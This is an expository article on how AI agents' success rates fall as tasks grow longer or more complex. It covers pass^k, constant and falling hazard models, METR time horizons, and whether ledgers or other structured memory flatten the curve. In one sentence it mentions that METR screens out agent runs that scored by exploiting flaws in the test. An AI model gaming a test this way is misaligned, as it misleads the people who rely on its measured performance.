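# How the reliability of AI agents falls as tasks grow more complex, and whether structured memory changes the curve

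## What agent reliability means and how agents keep track of information

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a search, a database query or an edit to a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or reaches a set limit. Companies use agents to write software, handle customers' requests and maintain records. Agents succeed less often as a task requires more steps, draws on more documents or involves more facts that change along the way. Engineers try to counter this by giving agents a memory, which may be an organised record, such as a table or graph, or a store of old text. The measured benefit of an organised record depends on how one defines success and memory.

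### Agents, steps and the context window

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A step is one turn of the loop, made up of an action and the result that the agent reads back. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents' memory, describes this formally. The environment has a state, which each action may change, and after each action the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of that state. A customer-service agent, for instance, sees only the rows of the company's database that its queries return. If it needs at step 60 something that it read at step 20, it must have kept that information somewhere.

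By default, an agent keeps information in its context window. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and the newest Claude models accept a million tokens. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results all take up space, so the window fills as the agent works. Accuracy and recall fall as tokens accumulate, though Anthropic describes the loss as gradual rather than sudden.

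Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a test of an agent measures the model and its harness together. The harness is the software that feeds the model its input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Most memory systems are part of the harness, so the same model can score quite differently with a different memory system.

### Two meanings of reliability

An agent usually counts as successful if it leaves its environment in the right state, whatever it reports. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the test checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

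The most common measure of reliability is average success, the share of all attempts that succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents serving simulated shop and airline customers, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k. This is the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.) To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 62%.

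An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts could have anywhere from a 17% to an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. If it finds every task equally hard, the chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The chance rises to about 51% if it always completes half of the tasks and completes the rest 60% of the time, and to 80% if it always completes four tasks out of five and never completes the fifth.

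*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) computes pass^k for each task and then averages the results. Raising the overall average success rate to the power k generally gives a different number. Even for a single task, raising the success rate to the power k assumes that runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often are not.

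Measured results fall between these extremes. In the shop tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and on about 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. Equally hard tasks would have given 2%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran much newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and access requests:

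| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 is nine points on average but grows to thirty when tasks are repeated. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only about 11% on every attempt.

Models also rarely succeed fully on every repeat of a hard coding task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 change requests in large codebases, chosen for their difficulty, with five runs per model on each request. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, which includes partial credit for incomplete solutions. But on 80 of the 100 requests, no model earned full credit on all five runs.

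*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Better memory might help an agent solve tasks it used to fail every time, or make it more consistent on tasks it used to solve only by luck. The average success rate alone cannot show which has happened, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only this average, too often from a single run.

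*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, using four dimensions borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering: consistency across runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. Pass^k measures only part of consistency. Across 15 models, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

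### Three ways for a task to grow

For an agent that keeps the accounts for four friends travelling together, the job can grow in at least three ways. It may need more steps, such as entering thirty payments in an app one after another, where errors can compound. The agent may have to find the same few facts in a longer chat, or among more receipts and earlier conversations. Or the facts may change more often, through refunds, repayments and corrections, each of which makes an older figure wrong.

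Most studies vary one of these and try to hold the others constant, which is difficult because the number of steps depends on the agent as well as the task. On the same 100 coding tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues recorded medians from 33 to 166 steps per run, depending on the model, and these medians had little relation to the models' scores. One alternative is to grade tasks by how long they take a skilled person, as the "time horizon" measure does.

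A test can also easily mix the effects of text length and state changes. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) built a test from pairs of contradictory facts, placing the newer fact after the older one and telling agents to trust the newer. They made versions of about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens by adding more pairs. The longest version therefore contains both more text and more overwritten facts, so either could explain a lower score.

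A result for one way that tasks grow may not hold for another. Zhao and colleagues report that memory systems often beat full context (giving the model the whole history) on tests built from conversations, but fall behind it on many tests built from logs of agents' actions. Their explanation is that conversation is full of filler, which a system can safely compress, whereas a log is dense with exact values and each entry depends on earlier ones. That seems plausible, and it is a reason not to treat a good score on conversation tests as evidence of how a system handles long sequences of actions.

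### Four ways to keep the travellers' accounts

The four friends are Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dario. Four events matter to what Chloe owes.

| Day | Event | Chloe owes Ana | Chloe owes Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana pays €240 for a hotel, shared by all four | €60 | €0 |
| 3 | Ben pays €90 for a dinner that Dario skips | €60 | €30 |
| 6 | The hotel refunds Ana €40 | €50 | €30 |
| 9 | Chloe gives Ana €20 in cash | €30 | €30 |

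On day 12, someone asks the agent how much Chloe owes Ana. The answer, €30, depends on the messages from days 1, 6 and 9, which are mixed in with several hundred others about trains and restaurants.

With **full context**, the agent reads the entire chat, so no information is lost beforehand. But the model must pick out the three messages and redo the arithmetic for every question, and if the chat outgrows the context window, part of it must be left out.

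**Raw retrieval** keeps the original text outside the window and fetches parts of it on demand. Software first splits the chat into pieces. An embedding model then turns each piece into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the pieces whose numbers lie closest, a procedure known as similarity search. Many systems add reranking: a second model reads the question next to each fetched piece and moves the most useful ones to the top. (Simpler versions, as Hu and colleagues note, match strings of text and use no neural network at all.)

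In the example, the search is most likely to miss Ana's message from day 6. It might read "good news, the hotel gave me 40 back", which mentions neither Chloe nor a debt. If the search misses it, the agent subtracts the €20 from the original €60 and answers €40. Reranking cannot fix this, because it only reorders what the search has already found. An agent that can search again after seeing the first results has a better chance of finding the message, but only if it detects that something may be missing.

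The agent can also write **free-form notes or summaries** as it works and read them later. A common form is compaction, in which the model summarises the contents of its context window when the window is nearly full, then continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that summarising too aggressively drops details that only later prove important. For example, the note "Chloe has paid back part of the hotel" is true but too vague to answer the question.

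**Structured memory** is a record with a fixed organisation that the agent updates as information arrives. The two right-hand columns of the table above are a small example; other forms include ledgers, linked notes and graphs of people, things and relations. On day 12 the agent only has to look up a cell. The harder step came earlier, when it had to recognise that the refund changed three people's debts, and any mistake made then stays in the record. If the agent enters the refund twice, Chloe's debt becomes €20, and every later answer repeats the mistake. The risk of lasting errors depends largely on whether the original messages are kept, and on whether the system stores only the latest balances or keeps every entry and uses ordinary code to add them up. If it keeps every entry, someone can at least find the duplicate.

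Zhao and colleagues divide any memory system into a stage that builds the memory from the history and a stage that retrieves from it when a query comes. A write error is a mistake in the first stage, such as a skipped, duplicated or invented entry. A read error is a failure in the second stage to retrieve information that is there, or to use it correctly. Full context has no building stage, so it has no write errors. A ledger can introduce write errors, but it is meant to make reading easier. Whether it works better overall probably depends on how often facts change and how carefully the model writes entries.

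Products combine these methods. According to Anthropic, the Claude apps summarise older messages when a conversation nears the limit but keep the full chat history for reference. They also use retrieval for larger collections of files.

### Two senses of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" in two senses. These correspond to two parts of the formal description of an agent's environment, its current state and the rules that determine how an action changes that state. In the first sense, a world model is a record of the state, such as who owes what today, which files exist, or which doors are open. The expenses table is a world model in this modest sense. In the second sense, a world model predicts what an action will do. If Ben sends Ana €30 through a payment app, it predicts whether the app will accept the transfer and what the balances will be afterwards.

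An agent can have accurate records without a good predictor, or the reverse. A perfect table of debts doesn't include the app's transfer limit, and a good predictor that starts from a wrong balance will forecast a wrong balance. Evidence that predictors help agents plan therefore doesn't show that records help them remember.

### A higher curve and a flatter one

A degradation curve plots success against task size. It has a starting level and a slope, and a memory system can improve either one. Suppose that full context answers 90% of questions correctly for chats of 100 messages, 75% for 1,000 and 60% for 10,000. System A scores 95%, 80% and 65%, which is better at every size, but it loses 15 points with each tenfold increase, the same as full context. System B scores 85%, 80% and 75%, so it starts below full context but loses only 5 points each time.

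A study that tested only chats of 1,000 messages would find A and B tied, each five points ahead of full context. It would not show that B is the best of the three at 10,000 messages and the worst at 100. Researchers need to measure at several sizes to tell a higher curve from a flatter one. Two sizes are the minimum, and more are better because a curve may hold steady for a while and then drop.

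A shallow slope can make an unreliable system look robust. A system that falls from 40% to 30% loses fewer percentage points than one that falls from 80% to 60%, but both lose a quarter of their successes. Scores near zero cannot fall much further, so a poor system's curve can look flat.

The choice between average success and pass^k also affects how steep the curve looks. If all tasks are equally hard, a drop in average success from 95% to 90% lowers the chance of succeeding on all eight repeats from 66% to 43%. This larger drop matters to someone who needs the same job done correctly every day.

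## Mathematical models of failure over many steps and of what memory can change

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of steps that must all go right. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p^n. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note that this formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task.

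Solving p^n = s for n gives the number of steps the agent can sustain at a required success rate s, n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% column is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten, which makes the task an agent can complete half the time about ten times longer. The same improvement looks negligible on a one-step test, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests understate progress.

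The formula also shows how raising the success curve differs from flattening it. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten at the outset and otherwise gets 99% of steps right. Its success rate is 0.9 × 0.99^n, or 54% at 50 steps and 12% at 200. A memory that prevents every misunderstanding raises these figures to 61% and 13%, but the agent still loses 1% of its remaining successes with each further step. A memory that instead halves the error rate per step raises them to 70% and 33%, and it flattens the curve because the agent then loses only 0.5% of its remaining successes with each step.

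### A constant chance of failure per minute

Steps differ in size, and agents split the same task into different numbers of steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) therefore measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that had timed people on 170 software and research tasks and run AI models on the same tasks.

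Ord's model comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that has survived so far. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the same relationship as p^n, but it doesn't require deciding what counts as a step. A 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed.

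One measured point then determines the whole curve. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter. This gap suggests that the real success curve starts falling earlier and has a longer tail than an exponential.

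### Accuracy that changes along the run

If the risk of failure varies from step to step, a product of different factors replaces p^n. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chance of surviving N steps as (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N), where λ_t is the chance that the run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. This formula holds for any process, so how λ_t changes during a run has to be measured.

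In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to the exponential. The probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/T)^κ), where T sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced by this and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The fit also agrees with METR's 80% horizons being four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which corresponds to κ between 0.82 and 0.63.

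In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) describe a quite different curve, in which accuracy stays near 100% as tasks lengthen, then falls, and finally flattens into a long tail. They gave three reasoning models from 2025 about 200,000 prompts with mechanical tasks, such as reversing a list or applying a long series of small calculations. A formula of the p^n kind fitted the results poorly. They explain the failures by small inaccuracies in how the model weighs earlier text, which add up over the length of the task and cause a wrong output only when their total crosses a threshold. The same inaccuracies affect every step, so errors at different steps are correlated. Their formula has two fitted parameters, a noise rate r and the number of independent directions in which the output can go wrong. With two such directions, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the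 length of the task.

The table compares the three shapes, scaled so that each passes through 50% at the same length. The falling-hazard column uses κ = 0.6, and the accumulated-noise column uses two error directions.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Falling hazard | Accumulated noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | nearly 100% |
| One half | 71% | 63% | 94% |
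| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% | 16% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 4% |

These curves are hard to tell apart when tests are only near the middle, but they give very different estimates of how much work the agent can do reliably. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. According to Ord, though, the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Nobody has enough data on very easy tasks to choose between them, so any stated 99% horizon is close to a guess.

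Exponential decay remains a reasonable default for controlled tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared exponential, threshold and linear decay on 36 combinations of model and task, and exponential decay fitted best in 28. In the other eight, accuracy held steady up to some task length and then fell, so tests on shorter tasks would not reveal the drop.

### Errors that get repaired

Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and undo it, so the assumption that one error ruins the task is too harsh. Wang and colleagues model this by treating a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and some chance of becoming clean again.

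Without repair, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 64% survive. A contaminated run still has a 5% chance of failing at each step, so only about one error in six is fatal. This lowers the effective loss from 3% per step to roughly 0.5%. The length at which half of the runs survive rises from about 44 steps to about 150, although the agent makes mistakes just as often. The parameters are illustrative, but they show that detecting errors can slow the decline in reliability as effectively as avoiding them.

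Small models repair far less than that. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use, as assessed by a judge model. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step recovered from the same share of its errors, and if recovery undid all the damage, its 50% horizon would grow only from 69 steps to 85.

Errors also tend to cluster. In the software engineering runs that *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. Part of that gap may arise because every step is more likely to go wrong on a hard task. Clustering can also make p^n inaccurate when p is based on the average error rate. At those two rates, about 4.8% of all steps in a long run would be wrong, so p^n would give a 37% chance of 20 correct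 steps in a row (0.952^20). The correct figure would be 54% (0.97^20), because a run with no errors so far has only a 3% risk of error at each step.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

When a test mixes easy and hard tasks, the overall success rate does not follow p^n, even if every single task does. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of the tasks and 95% on the other half, then at 50 steps it completes 95% of the easy tasks and 8% of the hard ones, or about 51% overall. Using the average accuracy per step, 97.45%, would give only 27% (0.9745^50). At 100 steps, the agent completes 46% of the tasks, while the same calculation gives 8%.

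In this test, 2.6% of runs fail at the first step. Among runs that have survived 50 steps, about 0.5% fail at the next one, and after 100 steps about 0.1% do. The rate falls because the hard tasks drop out, leaving nearly all easy ones. No task becomes safer, but someone who saw only the overall curve would conclude that the agent improves as it goes. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a useful starting hypothesis but not a confirmed law, and notes that actual runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce that pattern.

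Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026; not the lead author of AMA-Bench) proved that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks on which the hazard rises. Hamilton's fits therefore cannot show that agents become less likely to fail at each step as a task proceeds, and Ord's change of mind went further than the evidence.

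Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. In the example, an agent succeeds twice in a row on an easy 50-step task 90% of the time and on a hard one 0.6% of the time, an average of 46%. A single 100-step run has the same success rate, because two 50-step runs carry the same total risk as one 100-step run if the hazard within each task is constant. If the hazard really fell within a task, restarting would be riskier than continuing, and the rate of double success would match that of a single run longer than 100 steps. If the hazard rose, the rate would match that of a run shorter than 100 steps.

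When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard. That interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps given as a separate task. Zhao tested this assumption on a chain of small calculations and found it false. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the task continued to step 48.

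Better memory can reduce a risk of failure that grows because the agent loses track of what it has done, but it can do little about a curve that falls because the longer tasks in a test happen to be harder.

### Moving errors from reading to writing

Suppose the travelling friends from the earlier example ask for the total cost of their trip, which depends on n payments, each in a separate message. The agent must get all n payments right.

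A retrieval system that fetches a fixed number of pieces, k, cannot retrieve all n payments if n is greater than k, so the total is wrong however good the search is. If n is at most k and the search finds each relevant message with 99% probability, independently of the others, it finds all n with probability 0.99^n.

With a ledger, the agent enters each payment as it arrives, and ordinary code adds up the column. If e is the chance of a write error on any one payment, the probability that the ledger is still correct after n payments is (1 − e)^n. The table assumes that retrieval fetches 20 pieces and that both systems compute the final sum without error.

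| Payments the answer depends on | Retrieval of 20 pieces | Ledger, 1% write errors | Ledger, 0.2% write errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 0% | 61% | 90% |
| 250 | 0% | 8% | 61% |

The ledger's reliability has no sudden drop, but it still follows p^n, where p is now the chance of recording a payment correctly and n is the number of payments. At 250 payments, a 1% error rate makes the ledger almost as unreliable as retrieval. To be right 90% of the time at that size, the agent could make no more than one recording error in about 2,400 entries.

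Full context also has no cliff as long as the chat fits into the window. If the model overlooks or misreads each payment with probability d when it reads the whole chat, its success rate is (1 − d)^n. With d = 0.5%, that is 29% at 250 payments, better than the careless ledger but worse than the careful one. Structured memory moves the errors from reading to writing, so it flattens the curve relative to full context only if the agent leaves fewer uncorrected errors per record when writing than it would make when reading.

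Correcting errors can be enough to make an agent much more reliable. If a routine check, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement, catches and fixes four out of five write errors, a 1% error rate becomes 0.2% and success at 250 payments rises from 8% to 61%. The check must compare the ledger with an outside record, because a ledger with a duplicated payment can still add up.

This simple model leaves out several things that can change the comparison:

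- A retrieval agent may search repeatedly. With 20 pieces per search it needs at least 13 searches to cover 250 payments, and it must carry a subtotal from one to the next. In effect it then builds a ledger at question time, with the added difficulty of knowing when it has found everything.
- Many questions depend on only a few records. What Chloe owes Ana depended on three messages, so a ledger with 1% write errors would get it right 97% of the time, and retrieval would be nowhere near its limit. The gain from structure should be largest for totals, counts and balances.
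- Irrelevant messages can also cause write errors. If the agent invents an entry for one in a thousand of them, 500 remarks about trains and restaurants leave only a 61% chance that the ledger contains no invented entry.
- Some updates wipe out earlier mistakes. When a friend moves house, the new address replaces the old one, and it no longer matters whether the old one was right. A running balance builds on its previous value, so it keeps every past error.

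Write errors also differ from read errors in how they affect repeated questions. Suppose two systems each have a 61% chance of giving the right total. One uses a ledger that may contain write errors, and the other rereads the chat for each question and may misread it afresh. If the friends ask ten times, the ledger has a 61% chance of giving ten right answers and a 39% chance of giving ten wrong ones. The other system gets all ten right less than 1% of the time. A wrong ledger gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking again will not expose the mistake.

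### What a memory discards

If two different histories leave the same record, a system that answers only from that record must give the same answer for both. When the correct answers differ, it will be wrong about at least one of them. For example, Ana might pay €240 for the hotel and get €40 back, or she might pay €200 to begin with. Chloe owes her €50 either way. An agent that has stored only the balance cannot tell whether the hotel ever made a refund, however well it reasons when asked.

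*MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally for agents that read a long document in pieces. After each piece, the agent produces a new memory from the question, the piece, the old memory and anything it retrieves from earlier memories. It answers the question from the last memory. If the agent leaves out a fact when it reads a piece, that fact never enters any memory, so searching the memories cannot recover it.

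Their agents know the question from the start and still lose evidence, because a fact's importance may become clear only later. For example, an early message might say that the blue house has no heating, and a much later one that Ben has booked the blue house. If the question is whether Ben's room will be warm, an agent has little reason to keep the first message when it reads it. An agent that writes a memory during ordinary work has a harder task, because it does not yet know what it will be asked.

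As a remedy, Ji and colleagues propose a system that checks whether its final memory is sufficient and, if not, rereads the document with a narrower question about what is missing. They tested it on questions that require combining facts, in texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. With a four-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 45% for MemAgent, an earlier system that reads the text once. From the shortest texts to the longest, accuracy fell from 70% to 45% with rereading and from 68% to 40% with MemAgent, so rereading mostly raised the curve and only slightly flattened it.

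The argument does not apply to a system that keeps the original text and can return to it, or to one whose record holds everything the questions will require. For example, a list of balances is enough to settle debts, so the restaurant chatter can be discarded. But the record may lack the information needed to answer questions its designer did not foresee.

### What a transformer can track in one pass

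The theoretical case for writing things down comes from the structure of language models. Nearly all are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. A longer input makes each layer wider but does not add layers. Tracking a state through a long sequence of changes seems to require many operations one after another, and a single pass allows only a fixed number.

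Merrill and co-authors, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), analyse the problem with circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. Two classes matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input, and a gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Theorists have shown that a single pass of a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision stays within this class.
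- NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes only two inputs. It contains all of TC0.

A standard example of state tracking is a shell game, in which someone repeatedly rearranges a row of cups and asks where each one ended up. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that the game with five or more cups is complete for NC1, meaning every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If a transformer could solve it in one pass for sequences of any length, the two classes would be the same.

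Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody had published a proof as of August 2026, so the limit is conditional. It also assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the sequence grows without bound, that numerical precision is limited, and that the model must be right on every sequence. The limit does not rule out a large model tracking five cups through 50 moves in one pass.

Keeping accounts is one of the easier cases. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) lists the sum of arbitrarily many whole numbers among the typical problems in TC0. Payments can be added in any order, so a circuit can combine them in parallel. Order matters when cups are rearranged, because swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. The theoretical case for a written state is therefore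 stronger for things like files that an agent repeatedly renames and moves than for a total of expenses.

The model can remove this obstacle by writing down the position of every cup after each move. The next pass then only has to apply one move to the latest line, so the text supplies the sequential depth that the layers lack. This is the theoretical basis of chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

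A few short notes are not enough, however. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that if the number of written symbols grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the computation stays in TC0, because there are so few possible notes that a circuit can check all of them at once. For an input of 1,000 symbols, notes of ten binary digits have only 1,024 possible values, while notes of 1,000 digits have 2^1000. A ledger with an entry for each event easily exceeds this logarithmic limit, but a one-line summary does not.

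The result supports writing the state out, but doing so doesn't require a separate memory system. A reasoning model that has the full history can rebuild the state in its chain of thought each time someone asks about it. With a stored record, the model doesn't have to repeat that work or keep the whole history in its context window.

Other network designs can carry a state internally. Merrill and co-authors show that ordinary state-space models, which process text in sequence, share the transformer's limit, but that an extended version learned to track rearrangements with a single layer. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a network can follow n objects with a state of n − 1 numbers if every move is certain. If some moves are uncertain, the most direct exact method keeps a probability for every possible arrangement, which means 120 probabilities for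 five objects and more than three million for ten. Written records have a similar problem, because a ledger with one value per cell cannot represent this uncertainty. When a message leaves it unclear whether a refund has arrived, the agent has to guess or record the uncertainty in some other way.

A network may also fail to learn a solution that it can represent. According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers trained to track rearrangements learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, so success on short sequences need not carry over to long ones. Raju and Netrapalli see no sign of a representational limit in the failures they studied, because their models could write out intermediate steps and still made mistakes that accumulated noise explains. Writing down the state after every move makes long tracking possible in principle, but each write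 can introduce an error. If one write in a thousand is wrong, an agent that tracks the cups through 1,000 moves finishes with a correct record only 37% of the time.

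## Success rates on real tasks of increasing length

Ord's half-life model and Hamilton's Weibull curves both describe METR's measurements of how often agents complete tasks that take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier, so they are closer to paid work than the list reversals and chained calculations in the controlled studies.

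### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that starts by timing people on each task. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them largely the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) Because these people come to each task without background knowledge, a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

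Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and counted about four human attempts on a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs that gained their score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The chance of success on a task of human length t is

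1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness. If β is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The agent then succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h, on 67% of tasks half as long, on 33% of tasks twice as long and on 20% of tasks four times as long. A steeper curve brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

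### The record since 2025

METR's paper of March 2025 used 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Four of them show how much the numbers moved, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 suite | 50% horizon, 2026 suite |
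| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4.0–16) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

When METR revised its task set, its time horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The revision also raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest.

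This suite also soon became too easy for new models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For instance, when METR asked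 models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If longer tasks tend to need more judgment, success rates fall with length partly because the kind of work changes.

### Testing the half-life prediction

When METR first tested GPT-5, in August 2025, it reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko noted in *tdko's shortform*. The 80% horizon was therefore about 0.18 times the 50% horizon. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, it would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The table compares the constant-hazard curve with the logistic curve that passes through METR's two points.

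| Length of task for a person | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 93% | 86% |
| 44 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 1% | 17% |

On these figures GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and much more successful on long ones.

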